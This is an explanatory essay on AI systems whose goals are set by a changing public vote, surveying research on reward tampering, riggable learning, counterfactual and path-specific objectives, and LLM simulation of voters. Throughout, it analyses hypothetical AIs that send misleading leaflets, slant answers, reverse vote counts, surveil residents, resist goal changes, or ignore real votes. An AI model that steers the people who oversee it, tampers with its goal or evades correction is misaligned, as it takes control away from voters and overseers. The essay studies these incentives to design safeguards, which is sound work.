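Here *Q*<sub>G</sub>(*s*, *a*<sub>0</sub>) is the total future score, under the original goal *G*, of taking the action in state *s* and refusing any change. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses, and looks no further ahead. An AI with a road mandate would lose 0.5 points by spending money on leaflets, and they would protect nothing that it couldn't protect by refusing the new mandate without losing points. It therefore doesn't buy leaflets, and it accepts the new mandate to get the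 bonus.

Hudson proves that the method doesn't reduce performance before a change arrives, as long as the AI's goal doesn't include preserving that goal for its own sake. The proof assumes that an action has the same results whatever the agent's internal goal. The method also covers only changes that arrive through designated channels. A refusal would cancel the AI's new instructions but not the cut to the roads budget, so the AI would still expect 17.1 points with leaflets and 17 without. The method also doesn't discourage the AI from preventing a change when it can do so without sacrificing anything. For example, an AI that answers residents' questions all day could slant an answer about drainage with no extra effort.

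### Which version of the public judges the AI

All these designs leave open whose judgment should count when people change their minds. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* puts the problem in a dynamic-reward model. An ordinary model of sequential decisions describes how actions change the state of the world, *s*. This one also includes the person's state of mind, θ, which determines the reward function by which they judge the AI. Both can change at every step:

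$$T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

The model describes one person, but the paper suggests extending it to a group's combined preferences. For a city, θ could stand for whatever the residents currently want.

In the example of Bob the conspiracy theorist, the first attempt to convert him scores −100 and each later one +100. Leaving the original Bob alone earns 10 points a step. What the AI should do depends on whose judgment counts:

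| Objective | Who judges each step | Best policy towards the original Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at that step | Convert him, if there are at least three steps |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Convert him, even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | Bob as he is at that step, with no thought for later steps | Leave him alone |

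Under real-time reward, converting Bob scores −100 + 100 = 0 over two steps, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. Over three steps, converting him scores 100, compared with 30. Final reward is worse because it never counts the original Bob's objection. In the city example, an AI that follows each new vote has a real-time objective, and one bound to the first vote has an initial objective. A final objective would score all four years of the AI's work by the last vote, which would give it even more reason to influence that vote.

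Real-time reward can also favour a change that everyone opposes. In another of the paper's examples, a person's original self gives the AI 5 points for leaving them alone and 0 for influencing them. The changed self gives 25 and 20 for the same actions. Both selves prefer to be left alone, yet over two steps the AI scores 25 by influencing the person once and then stopping, and only 10 by never influencing them. The city's scoring has the same flaw, because the AI can earn more points under the road mandate. A standard agent could gain from a campaign that supporters of roads and supporters of flood protection would both prefer not to have.

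### Lock-in and the planning horizon

Initial reward protects Bob only if he starts out as his original self. If the AI first learns his preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist, its best policy is to keep him that way and to convert him again if he recovers. The paper calls this reward lock-in, adapting a term from debates about advanced AI fixing a whole society's values. Asking Bob again every year might not help, because he would ask to stay as he is. Likewise, if a misleading campaign had swung a city's first vote, binding the city's AI to the result would preserve the campaign's effect.

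A vote may make the same result more likely next time, even without a campaign. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Residents who slightly preferred roads at the first vote might prefer them more strongly at the second because they had voted for them.

An AI that follows people's initial reward can still change them. The paper adapts a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek longs to be a poet although it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition persuades him to become a poet and keeps him at it. He then hates every step, each of which scores −10 points by his new standards, but the AI is doing well by his old ones. Similarly, an AI bound to a vote for roads could continue a programme that residents had come to detest.

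The results also depend on how far ahead the AI plans. A longer horizon gives it time for more kinds of influence and makes it worthwhile to accept an early loss, as with Bob. The paper proves a general version of this result for cases with two reward functions and one irreversible change. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, an AI with a real-time objective and a long enough horizon will always cause the change.

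A short horizon can cause a different problem by leaving out the later harms of influence. A recommender system that looks one step ahead offers clickbait because it counts the immediate click but not the user's later loss of trust. Under myopic reward, the system also keeps showing conspiracy theories to Bob if he already believes them. If the city scored its AI month by month, the AI would have little reason to work on influencing a vote a year away, but good reason to fill potholes with any material that would look smooth until the end of the month.

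Two stories with the same scores can lead us to opposite views of what the AI should do. In another example, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana off the couch. She resents the first nudge (−100) but, once energised, welcomes every later one (+100). Many people who would condemn the AI for converting Bob might want the trainer to persist. No formula that uses only the scores can separate the two cases, so a city can't rely on such a formula to distinguish propaganda from education.

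The paper examines eight objectives. The others include judging by the preferences people would have had without the AI, judging by one privileged set of preferences, and allowing only influence that every version of the person would accept. Each of the eight either rewards undesirable influence in some cases or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. The examples are tiny and use invented numbers, so they show that an objective can fail but not how often it would. The introduction still expresses cautious hope, since people help one another acceptably without having settled the question.

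### Precommitment and the claims of later voters

People sometimes want to bind their future selves. In the paper's opening example, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant that always obeyed her latest request could not hold her to the first one.

A city can have equally good reasons to bind itself. A half-built levee protects nobody, and voters may lose interest in finishing it after a few dry years. Constitutions similarly put some rights beyond the reach of ordinary majorities so that people can't vote them away in anger or fear. An AI gives the city another reason to commit in advance, because a vote held before the AI enters service is the only one it has no chance to influence. If voters later come to favor roads over the levee, the cause may be new evidence or two years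 of talking to an AI that preferred roads.

The case for later voters is at least as strong. By the second vote, some of the first voters will have moved away or died, and others will have grown old enough to vote. Thomas Jefferson made this argument in a 1789 letter to James Madison, holding that the earth belongs to the living and that laws should therefore lapse after about 19 years. Madison replied that the living also benefit from improvements the dead left behind, and so have obligations to them. A levee is one such improvement. But Madison's reply supports maintaining what earlier voters built more than it supports doing everything they wanted next.

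Earlier voters can also be wrong. Hudson lists three reasons to change an AI's goal: its designers specified it badly, the AI learned it badly, or people now want something else, perhaps because of information the AI gave them. Binding the AI to the first vote prevents correction in all three cases. The third case is also an argument against discounting later votes just because the AI influenced them, since learning something from an honest AI is a good reason to change one's mind.

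Precommitting to the rules of the vote seems easier to defend than precommitting to the choice of job. If the city entrenches who may vote, when the polls open and who counts the ballots, it limits the AI's opportunities to steer the vote without taking away anything later voters are likely to miss. Entrenching road repair itself would lock in a goal that is easy for the AI, even if there were also good reasons for choosing it.

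### Fixed terms

With fixed terms, the city keeps a mandate for a set period and then votes again on a date nobody can move. The AI gets time to finish its work, and residents know when they can change its job.

The length of the term affects the AI's incentive to steer the vote. Suppose the AI can earn 10 points a year on roads or 1 on flood protection, and it loses 1 point by running a campaign that shifts the probability of a vote's outcome by ten percentage points.

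| Term | Votes in 12 years | Gain from each campaign, before cost | Gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 12 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Two years | 6 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Four years | 3 | 3.6 | 2.6 |

With annual votes, a standard agent does better by not campaigning. This assumes that each campaign affects only one vote, which fits the evidence that an AI conversation retains well under half of its effect after about a month. The advantage disappears if campaigning takes almost no extra effort, as it might for an AI that already talks to residents every day. Annual votes would also make it hard to build a levee.

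A better safeguard might be to score the AI only on what happens before each term ends. It would then gain nothing from the next vote, however long the term. But the road reward function measures the surface after five years, so with a two-year term the AI's score would depend on what happens after the next vote. If the city measured the surface after two years instead, it might get roads that last only two years.

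The developer could also lengthen the horizon by accident. The paper on changing reward functions describes recommender systems that choose one video at a time, picking whichever is expected to lead to the longest viewing session. If developers repeatedly retrain such a system on the sessions it produces, it can end up with the same policy as a system that plans the whole session. Its effective horizon is then the longest period covered by any measure used to train it. An AI that the city scores term by term could therefore learn to steer votes if its developer retrained it between terms on ten years of results.

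Fixed terms need an exception for emergencies, such as a flood in the first month of a road mandate. The city could allow an early change if 60% of voters wanted one. That requires a 20-point margin, so a small shift in opinion makes almost no difference when voters are evenly divided and the forecast is uncertain by 4 points. Steering opinion would become worthwhile again if support for a change approached 60%. A 58% majority would also have to wait for the next scheduled vote, which is easier to accept if that vote is one year away rather than ten.

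### How much riggability to accept

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify as it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and this applies to a city that votes again while its AI is working. A process is unriggable only if the AI's policy has no effect on the expected reward function. But people revise a mandate in response to what they see, and much of what they see is the AI's work. For example, more people vote for roads if the AI has built one well, and fewer do if it has botched one. The process would be unriggable only if these effects cancelled exactly.

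The same strictness makes the warning less alarming, because a vote counts as riggable whether the AI can shift its odds by a tenth of a percentage point or by ten percentage points. In the four-year example, the smaller shift is worth 0.009 points to a standard agent and the larger one 0.9. A city could reasonably accept the smaller shift in return for the right to change its mind.

Riggability also describes the learning process, and a riggable vote is dangerous only if the AI has a reason to rig it. An AI that ignores changes to its goal has no such reason as long as the vote affects little else. Everitt and colleagues suggest extending this design to the learning process, so that the AI plans as if the rule for setting its goal will never change. The city could then lower the voting age or replace the vote with a citizens' panel, and the AI would have no reason to defend the old rule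 unless the new one also changed the AI's budget.

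## Aiming at a public will the AI cannot change

A city that keeps voting while its AI works can tolerate a little riggability or change what the vote is for. So far, the result of the vote has been the AI's goal. The city could instead make the goal a fact about the residents that the AI cannot alter, and use the vote only as evidence of that fact. If the AI then steered the vote, it would only mislead itself. Researchers have proposed two such facts: what the residents really want, and what they would have decided if the AI had kept to some harmless default.

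### Votes as evidence

Everitt and colleagues call the first approach direct learning. The reward function that people intend, Θ\*, is fixed and hidden, and the AI's score depends on it alone. The AI starts with a prior over the possible values of Θ\* and updates it after each vote, *D*, using a likelihood:

$$P(D_{t+1}\mid\Theta^*,S_t,A_t)$$

This is the probability of each result given what residents want, the state of the city and what the AI has just done.

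Suppose a city's residents are equally likely to want roads or flood protection, and without the AI's leaflets they vote for what they want 95% of the time. The leaflets don't affect the vote if residents want roads. If residents want flood protection, the leaflets raise the chance of a vote for roads from 5% to 25%. The AI scores nothing for working on the project residents didn't want.

| | Chance of a vote for roads | Probability that residents want roads, after such a vote | AI's expected score, before paying for leaflets |
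|---|---|---|---|
| No leaflets | 0.50 | 0.95 | 5.23 |
| Leaflets, and the likelihood allows for them | 0.60 | 0.79 | 5.13 |
| Leaflets, and the likelihood overlooks them | 0.60 | 0.95 | 6.08 |

In the second row, the AI knows that its leaflets may have produced the result, so it treats a vote for roads as weaker evidence of what the public wants. Because the leaflets make its evidence worse, it would not send them even if doing so lost it no points. In the third row, the AI has learned from past campaigns that leaflets work, but its rule for interpreting votes ignores them. Sending them gains it more than 0.8 points and loses it 0.5, and the process is riggable again.

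The third row is hard to avoid because the designers have to write the likelihood themselves. The AI observes votes but never Θ\*, so it cannot learn from data how the two are related. Designers commonly assume that people are roughly rational and usually choose what serves their goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption does not describe data the AI has tampered with. A city would need a likelihood that accounted for photographs, reminders, polling dates and slanted answers about drainage.

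Even if the likelihood is correct, the vote may have little influence. As with "safer streets", the AI repairs roads unless the probability that residents want flood protection exceeds 10/11. If residents voted for what they wanted only 90% of the time, the AI would repair roads whatever the result. A direct learner also ignores any vote it considers uninformative. This is useful if the vote was a mistake, but with a wrong likelihood the AI might dismiss every vote held after a storm as panic.

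The method shares two assumptions with the AI that ignores changes of goal: a vote affects the world only through the AI, and the reward does not depend on the result itself. It also assumes that residents' wishes reveal nothing about how the world works. If people want levees because they have watched the river rise, their votes also carry information about flooding, and the AI may have a reason to influence the voting to get more of that information. If all three assumptions hold, the AI's only incentive concerning the vote is to make it more informative about Θ\*.

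### Whether there is a will to discover

Direct learning assumes that the residents as a group want something before anyone counts their votes. Two classic works of political theory cast doubt on this. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent collective ranking. He proved that no such rule can simultaneously handle every set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options only by how people rank those two, and avoid always copying the same person.

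Reasonable voting methods can pick different winners from the same preferences, and whoever controls the agenda can exploit this. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker therefore denied that a result expresses a popular will, and valued elections mainly because they let voters remove officials. With the 23 voters described by Conitzer and colleagues, for example, A, B and C each win under one of three respectable methods. A direct learner would have no popular will to discover in that case, and whoever wrote its prior and likelihood would in effect choose the winner.

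In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's historical examples and argued in reply that their cycles rested on mistaken reconstructions of what people had preferred, and that real cycles are rare. Theory gives this some support, because majority preferences do not form a cycle if voters all see the options as lying along one line and each prefers options closer to their own favourite. Arrow's theorem also does not apply when there are only two options. But somebody has to reduce a city's needs to two options, and Ana, Ben and Ruth's answers conflicted even over a single levee.

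Mackie's reply seems strong enough to defend direct learning in ordinary cases, but not to serve as a general foundation. A city could ask residents to rank the options and check whether one beats each of the others head to head. If none does, the city has to specify a procedure, and the AI's target becomes that procedure's result.

### What residents would have decided

The counterfactual method starts from a procedure, so it doesn't require a public will that exists independently of any procedure. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with a third version of their envelope example. The agent must maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope in an hour's time if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own note and put it in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that note about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

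The construction works for any learning process ρ. The designers choose a baseline policy π and, for each possible environment μ, work out which histories π would produce there. They apply ρ to each of those histories and average the results:

$$P(R\mid\eta_\pi,\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi,\mu)\,P(R\mid h,\rho)$$

The policy the AI actually follows appears nowhere on the right. The rule η<sub>π</sub> depends only on the environment, as the definition of an uninfluenceable process requires. (The comparison agent in the gridworld, which took whatever goal the mother would have given, used this rule.)

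Suppose the baseline policy is for the city's AI to send residents nothing, and the vote could then go either way. If the AI follows the baseline, the real vote is the one it has to predict, so it learns its goal for certain and expects 5.5 points. If it sends leaflets that turn one in five flood victories into road victories, it can no longer tell whether a win for roads would have happened anyway. Its expected score falls to 5.4, and to 4.9 after it pays for the leaflets.

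Reversing the count does not help the AI either. In a wet winter, the software would have recorded a vote for flood protection if the AI had not tampered with it, so flood protection remains the goal. The algebraic repair could not prevent this trick.

Everitt and colleagues draw the method as a twin diagram, with two copies of most nodes. One copy shows what really happens, and the other shows what would have happened under the baseline policy. Arrows run to the reward from the state of the real city and the mandate of the imagined city. No path runs from the AI's real actions to the imagined mandate. The real mandate can affect the reward only by informing the AI's later actions, so the AI can gain from influencing the real mandate only by making it a better guide to the imagined mandate.

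With this approach, the designers don't have to write a likelihood. Votes have causes that an AI can study, and if those causes work the same way in the real and imagined worlds, the AI can learn to estimate the imagined result. An AI that is unsure of its future mandate can also prepare for several, unlike the AI that ignored changes of goal and stripped every main road. But the assumption about effects outside the AI still applies. If a real vote for flood protection cuts the roads budget, an AI whose imagined mandate is roads has a reason to prevent that vote.

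### The incentive to find out

Both methods leave the AI with an incentive to gather information. In March, three months before the vote, an AI that has to choose a job without knowing the result repairs roads and expects 5 points, because it will be right half the time. If it knew what residents would decide, it would expect 5.5 points, so it would give up as much as 0.5 points to find out early.

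This has some welcome effects, since an honest vote with an accurate count is good evidence. But Everitt and colleagues warn of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user, and a city's AI might read private messages, phone the same households every evening or try to match ballots to names. Uninfluenceability prevents the AI from influencing what its goal is, but doesn't restrict how it finds out. A city would need separate rules on surveillance, and the AI would have an incentive to get round them because it gains from information.

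### Uninfluenced and idealised publics

Even a public that the AI hasn't influenced can be wrong, for instance because it has misread the flood maps. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious target: what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. The AI would act where those extrapolated wishes agree. In the city, it would work out what residents would choose if they understood the maps. If they would still disagree about roads and levees, the AI might have no instruction to follow.

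The uninfluenced public differs from the real one only in the AI's conduct, so a city can look for evidence about it among people who have had little contact with the AI. Nobody can observe fully idealised residents. The closest real approximation is a deliberative poll, which *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes as showing what a representative sample would think with more time and resources. Organisers poll a random sample and give it balanced material. Participants then discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and the organisers poll them again. Average opinions often change substantially, so the idealised public can want different things from the uninfluenced one.

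Idealisation also gives discretion back to whoever extrapolates. An AI that scores 10 on roads could conclude that better-informed residents would favour roads. The target would be fixed in principle, but unless the city had also fixed the rule for calculating it, the AI could interpret these hypothetical residents' wishes in a way that favoured roads.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* classes Yudkowsky's proposal as a privileged reward, a single chosen set of preferences used to evaluate everything the AI does. Somebody has to choose that set on moral grounds. To satisfy the privileged preferences, the AI may also push people away from them, as happens to Derek, the reluctant poet, if his early ambition is privileged.

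A natural-shift reward is closer to the counterfactual method. It judges each step by the preferences the person would have had at that moment if the AI had done nothing:

$$\sum_t\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Here π<sub>noop</sub> is the policy of inaction. Under it, people can still change their minds for their own reasons, so using it avoids locking in their initial preferences. But it still fails in Derek's case. Without the AI, he would never take up poetry and would keep longing for it, so the AI judges his miserable career as a poet by that longing.

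Clickbait causes a similar failure. A user who had never seen the system's clickbait would still trust its recommendations, and each new piece of clickbait scores well by that user's standards. So the system keeps serving clickbait while the real user becomes disillusioned. A natural-shift reward also excludes any improvement the AI might make to people's preferences, such as by helping them understand the flood maps better.

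### Choosing a baseline and keeping it current

"If we had not turned you on" is clear enough for an envelope. In a city that had never switched on its AI, nobody would hold a vote on what the AI should do. The main alternatives have problems too:

| Baseline | What the imagined residents live with | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The city never switches the AI on | Old roads and old levees | There is no vote about the AI's work to predict |
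| A human contractor does the work | The contractor's roads and levees | Someone has to guess how fast and how well |
| The AI works from a fixed plan and sends nothing about the vote | Roads and levees much like the real ones | The plan itself affects how people vote |

The third option seems the most workable. It lets residents judge the AI by its results and, if the plan names the streets, rules out tricks such as repairing likely voters' streets first. The choice of baseline still matters as much as the choice of voting method, so the city would have to choose the baseline publicly before the AI starts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* concedes that inaction is hard to define in practice, and recommends more caution about influence where defining inaction is hardest.

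Under the first two baselines, the imagined city becomes less like the real one over time. Suppose the AI repaves every main road in its first two years. The real residents now have smooth roads and want levees, but the imagined residents, who never had the AI, still have potholes and vote for roads again. An AI that followed the imagined vote would resurface good roads indefinitely.

The city could restart the comparison at each election and ask how residents would vote if the AI followed the baseline from now on. The two worlds would then diverge for at most one term. But each new comparison would begin with the opinions residents really hold, including any the AI had given them. An AI that earned points over several terms could steer opinion in the first term to get an easy baseline in the second. Restarting is safe only if the AI's score for each term does not depend on anything that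 happens later.

### When the real vote disagrees

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real update to its reward function if the update would not have happened under the baseline. In the city, residents may eventually vote for flood protection while the AI calculates that, left alone, they would have chosen roads. The AI would then overrule the election based on its own estimate.

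News cannot explain the gap, because an event such as a flood in April affects both the real and the imagined residents. If the AI has kept to its baseline policy, the two votes are the same vote, so a gap means that the AI has departed from the baseline or that its prediction is wrong. The city can check for a departure without a model of public opinion, by comparing the AI's messages and work orders with the plan.

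A sensible rule might let the real vote stand unless auditors find a departure, in which case the city votes again. This gives up part of the guarantee, since an AI bound by the real vote can gain from any steering the auditors miss, but it keeps elections from becoming advisory. Everitt and colleagues also suggest that designers who lose confidence in the method can replace the learning rule with one that returns the current mandate. An AI that ignores changes to its learning rule would have no reason to resist the replacement.

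### Predicting votes that nobody holds

If the AI has departed from the baseline, someone still has to estimate how people would have voted under it. Language models that simulate survey respondents are the obvious tool, and researchers have tested them on actual surveys and elections.

The models predict individuals' answers moderately well. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) built simulated copies of about 2,000 Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions. The copies matched people's answers 71.7% of the time, while the people matched their own earlier answers 81.7% of the time. Copies are less accurate when they are built from less information. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that on a long-running American social survey, agents built from interviews reached 83% of people's own consistency, while agents given only demographics reached 74%. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*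 (2026) cites a test with weaker results, in which the answers of copies and originals had an average correlation of only 0.20 across 164 outcomes.

A city needs the total, though, and individual errors can cancel out. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used choices that 267 Brazilians made between pairs of policies from the 2022 presidential campaign. The best model, trained on half the participants, correctly predicted 76.7% of the other half's choices. The choices of a random 5% of participants explained about 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were with the whole group. Adding a model's predictions for other participants raised that to about 75%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and all predicted the choices of liberals and graduates better than those of other people.

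Prediction errors cancel out only if they point in different directions. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 predict the votes of 5,141 Americans in the 2020 presidential election. It predicted 85% of the votes correctly and missed the overall Democratic share by 3.1 percentage points. But it put men's Democratic share 10.6 points too low and made the gap between men and women about three times too large. Running the model five times did not reduce these errors, because it gave the same answer every time for more than 99% of voters. An instruction not to under-represent racial groups raised the largest error for any racial group from 12.4 points to 25.8.

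The leaflets needed to convert only half a per cent of voters, so a correction with an overall error of 3.1 points could be off by six times the effect of the steering. Later models have not solved this problem. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had the smallest error on new survey questions, but about 3.3% of its answers would still have had to change to match the real distribution.

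The test closest to a city's problem had models predict how a public would change its mind, and its results are less encouraging still. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) recreated a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. It used 498 agents based on the records of real respondents and ran them on six models.

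| Share in favour of resuming | Real panel | Simulated panels, six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before receiving information | 57.0% | 28.7% to 89.0% |
| After reading both sides' arguments | 59.3% | 34.0% to 63.3% |
| After deliberation | 59.2% | 30.6% to 49.1% |

All six simulations ended with a majority for the side that lost in reality. The models gave the real outcome correctly when asked directly, so a lack of that information didn't cause the mismatch. The agents' positions also shifted almost as much without access to what the others had written. The real deliberation lasted three days and included experts, which the simulation left out, but the models were already far apart before discussion began.

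*Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) warns that social, economic or political changes can also make such a model worse at predicting what citizens want. If a simulator's output sets the mandate, the simulator becomes the value source. An AI that supplied the simulator's data, for instance by summarising residents' letters, could then rig the process by influencing the simulator instead of the voters. Gudiño-Rosero also studies attacks in which hidden instructions in participants' text change the consensus that a model writes.

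A city could avoid simulation by keeping some residents from talking to the AI. If 1,000 randomly chosen residents dealt only with the clerk's office, their votes would estimate the uninfluenced result to within about 3 percentage points, without a model's built-in bias. With 10,000 residents, the margin would fall to 1 point, which is enough to detect a large campaign but not one that moved half a per cent of voters. These residents would still hear from their neighbours and drive on the AI's roads, so their votes could show the effect of talking to the AI but not the effect of its work.

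## Leaving influence on the vote out of the objective

An AI that aims at an imagined vote may overrule the real one. Farquhar and colleagues propose a method that lets the real vote stand. The AI carries out whatever mandate residents give it, but when it compares its options before the vote, it assumes that nothing it does will change the chance of a road mandate, so it counts the cost of leaflets but no benefit from them.

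### Scoring an action with the vote held fixed

Farquhar and colleagues call this a path-specific objective, because the AI gets credit only for effects that reach its reward along certain paths in the causal diagram. The designers first divide the world into delicate state, *Z*, and everything else, *S*. Political opinion is delicate partly because there may be no defensible way to rank people's opinions. Designers may also choose not to reward a result even when they could define it, much as a court expects judges to apply the law whatever the political consequences. In the city, *Z* would include opinions, turnout, the counting software, the interpretation of the result and the mandate. *S* would include roads, levees and money.

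Next, the designers choose a default action, *ā*, and predict how the delicate state would develop after it. They then score every possible action *a* as if the delicate state had developed that way:

$$V(a)=\mathbb{E}\big[U_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\big]$$

Here *U* is the total reward, π is the policy the AI expects to follow afterwards, and *Z*<sub>ā</sub> is the delicate state that the default action would produce. A standard agent would use *Z*<sub>a</sub>, the delicate state that its own action produces.

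Suppose the default is to send nothing, which leaves a 0.5 chance of a road mandate. Without leaflets the AI expects 5.5 points. With them it expects

$$0.5\times10+0.5\times1-0.5=5.0$$

so, unlike a standard agent, it doesn't send them.

The method also stops two tricks that worked against other designs. If the AI reverses the counting software in autumn, it gains nothing, because it still scores that decision by the mandate a correct count would have produced. Under another design, sending leaflets to protect its roads budget raised the AI's expected score from 17 to 17.1. With the odds of the second vote held at 0.5, the leaflets lower the score from 17 to 16.5, because the budget depends on the vote and the AI's calculation no longer includes any effect of leaflets on the vote.

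The objective doesn't penalize steering the vote, though. A slanted answer about drainage that takes no extra effort scores 5.5, the same as a fair one. The city would have to break such ties some other way, perhaps with a small reward for accuracy.

### Three ways to set the baseline

The designers need a prediction of the delicate state, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to make one.

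| Baseline | What the city would assume | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Opinion moves as it would if the AI followed a trusted default policy, such as a published work plan and no messages about the vote | Designers can simulate the whole system well |
| State | Opinion follows its usual trend, such as a small rise in support for levees after each wet month | Designers know the trend |
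| Fixed state | Opinion stays where today's poll puts it | Opinion is measurable and changes little |

The policy baseline is the most principled of the three, and the other two are rougher substitutes. Whichever the city uses, the prediction must not depend on the action it helps to score. If the city scored sending leaflets with a poll taken after they arrived, the chance of a road mandate would be 0.6 again, and sending them would score higher than not sending them.

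The baseline shouldn't depend on the AI's general habits either. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) describes an earlier version of the idea, which holds the ignored channel at whatever the AI's own behaviour makes likely. In Taylor's example, an AI can either shut down at once or make ten paperclips, which leads someone to press its shutdown button. It scores 10 for making the paperclips if nobody presses the button, and 10 for shutting down if somebody does. Whichever option it plans to take, the other looks better once it treats the state of the button as fixed. The only stable solution is to choose between them at random with equal probability. A city that forecast its vote from its AI's habits could get similarly erratic behaviour.

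The choice of baseline also determines whether the AI prepares for a change of mandate. If the city permanently fixes the present mandate, the AI ignores changes of goal and might strip every main road just before losing the vote. If the prediction gives each mandate a 0.5 chance, the AI has reason to keep the roads usable. *Human Control* (2023) describes the same feature in a special case of the method called causal indifference, in which an agent prepares for a possible shutdown instruction without trying to affect whether it comes.

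### The barging experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. The agent can push the person into the water and walk through.

A standard agent barges. If the designers had thought to subtract 11 points for barging, its true score would be −1. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and scores every plan as if the person will stay on the path. Barging then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long way and scores 1.

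The researchers next made the agent act at random 10% of the time, so it occasionally pushed the person in by accident. When that happened, the agent took the short way, because the path was now clear. Its average score, including the penalty for pushing, was 0.9. An agent that took the long way after an accident would have received the same penalty and a smaller reward.

The city's AI would treat an unintended change in the vote in the same way. Suppose its road closures annoy drivers and raise the chance of a flood mandate from 0.5 to 0.6, and flood protection wins. The path-specific AI builds levees. An AI that follows the vote as it would have gone without the closures calculates a probability of 0.1/0.6, or one in six, that roads would have won. It expects 10 × 1/6 ≈ 1.7 points from repairing roads and 1 × 5/6 ≈ 0.8 from building levees, so it repairs roads even though flood protection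 won.

Farquhar and colleagues class the counterfactual vote as a special case of their method, but the two start the comparison at different points. The counterfactual AI compares the real city with a hypothetical one that split from it when the AI was deployed, while the path-specific AI starts again from the real city at every decision. The path-specific AI can't gain by steering opinion in one term to get an easier baseline in the next, because at each decision it evaluates its options as if opinion will follow its default course from then on, including in later terms.

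The drawback is that a vote the AI has distorted by accident still counts. The AI may also have little left to learn if influence is the only way to succeed. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) trained agents with path-specific objectives in two games. In a war game, the objective was designed to produce an honest policy. In the other game, an agent could gain only by influencing its opponent, and it learned nothing.

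### Recommendations that changed users anyway

The method's second test used a simulated news service from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). A recommender picks a topic for each user and earns a point for a click. Users who like their topic come back more often, and seeing any topic makes them more interested in it. Each recommender learns only from immediate clicks, so it should have no incentive to change its users for the sake of later clicks. But the researchers also trained a population of recommenders together and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best. This outer selection rewarded recommenders whose users had become easier to predict, and users' interests changed faster and further.

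Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate, because they thought a service may fairly win loyalty by being good. When choosing which recommenders to copy, they scored each one as if interests had followed a baseline. All three baselines reduced the drift in interests by the end of training, the policy baseline slightly more than the others, and accuracy barely fell. Loyalty changed as much as before, as intended. The extra calculation added less than 15% to training time.

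Interests still drifted, as they did even under random recommendations. An accurate recommender keeps showing people what they already like, which strengthens their interest in it whether or not anyone benefits.

The selection step can cause the same problem in cities. Suppose a company runs the same kind of AI in 50 cities and copies the ones that earn the most. Some will have earned more because they happened to tip a vote towards roads. Unless the company also scores the AIs with the vote held fixed, copying the top earners brings back the incentive to influence the vote, which the company had removed from each AI's own planning.

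### Whether political opinion is stable

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world stable if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but withstands fumbling, or even use as a mallet. The method is safe only if opinion is stable in this sense. They suggest that political beliefs may be, since people hear arguments from many directions.

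This has some support, because ordinary campaigning and Kalla's covert chatbot had small effects, and influence that nobody is aiming should usually have smaller ones.

Other evidence points the other way. Kanwal and Tran cite survey research in which the wording and order of questions systematically changed people's answers. They also cite a randomised study from before the 2018 US election, in which people who stopped using Facebook became less politically polarised. Nobody had given Facebook the goal of polarising its users. But polarisation can push two sides apart without changing the vote margin, so the study doesn't show that Facebook would have swung a vote.

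The argument from many directions is also weaker in a city with one AI. Rival campaigns partly cancel out, but a habit of the city's AI reaches everyone who uses it. Farquhar and colleagues give the case of a user for whom the most interesting content also happens to be radicalising. In the city, if most questions are about potholes, an AI that answers them well will keep reminding residents of potholes, and it may move votes towards roads as effectively as if it were trying to.

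A side effect that shifts the vote by one point matters far more in an even race than when one side leads by eight points. Political opinion is therefore probably stable enough to withstand such side effects when the vote is lopsided, but not when it is close.

Holding opinion fixed can also make side effects worse. Elected officials avoid noisy roadworks at three in the morning partly because angry residents vote. A path-specific AI expects no loss of votes from noise, so it will work at night if that is faster. The city therefore has to include noise directly in the score, along with anything else residents would punish at the polls.

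### Effects that no experiment can isolate

To calculate a path-specific score exactly, the AI has to know what would happen if its action had all its usual effects except those on delicate state. In general, no experiment can measure this. Suppose the AI repaves a road a year before the vote. The smooth road counts towards its score, but residents must judge the AI as if it had followed the default and left the road full of holes. An experimenter can't create both conditions at once.

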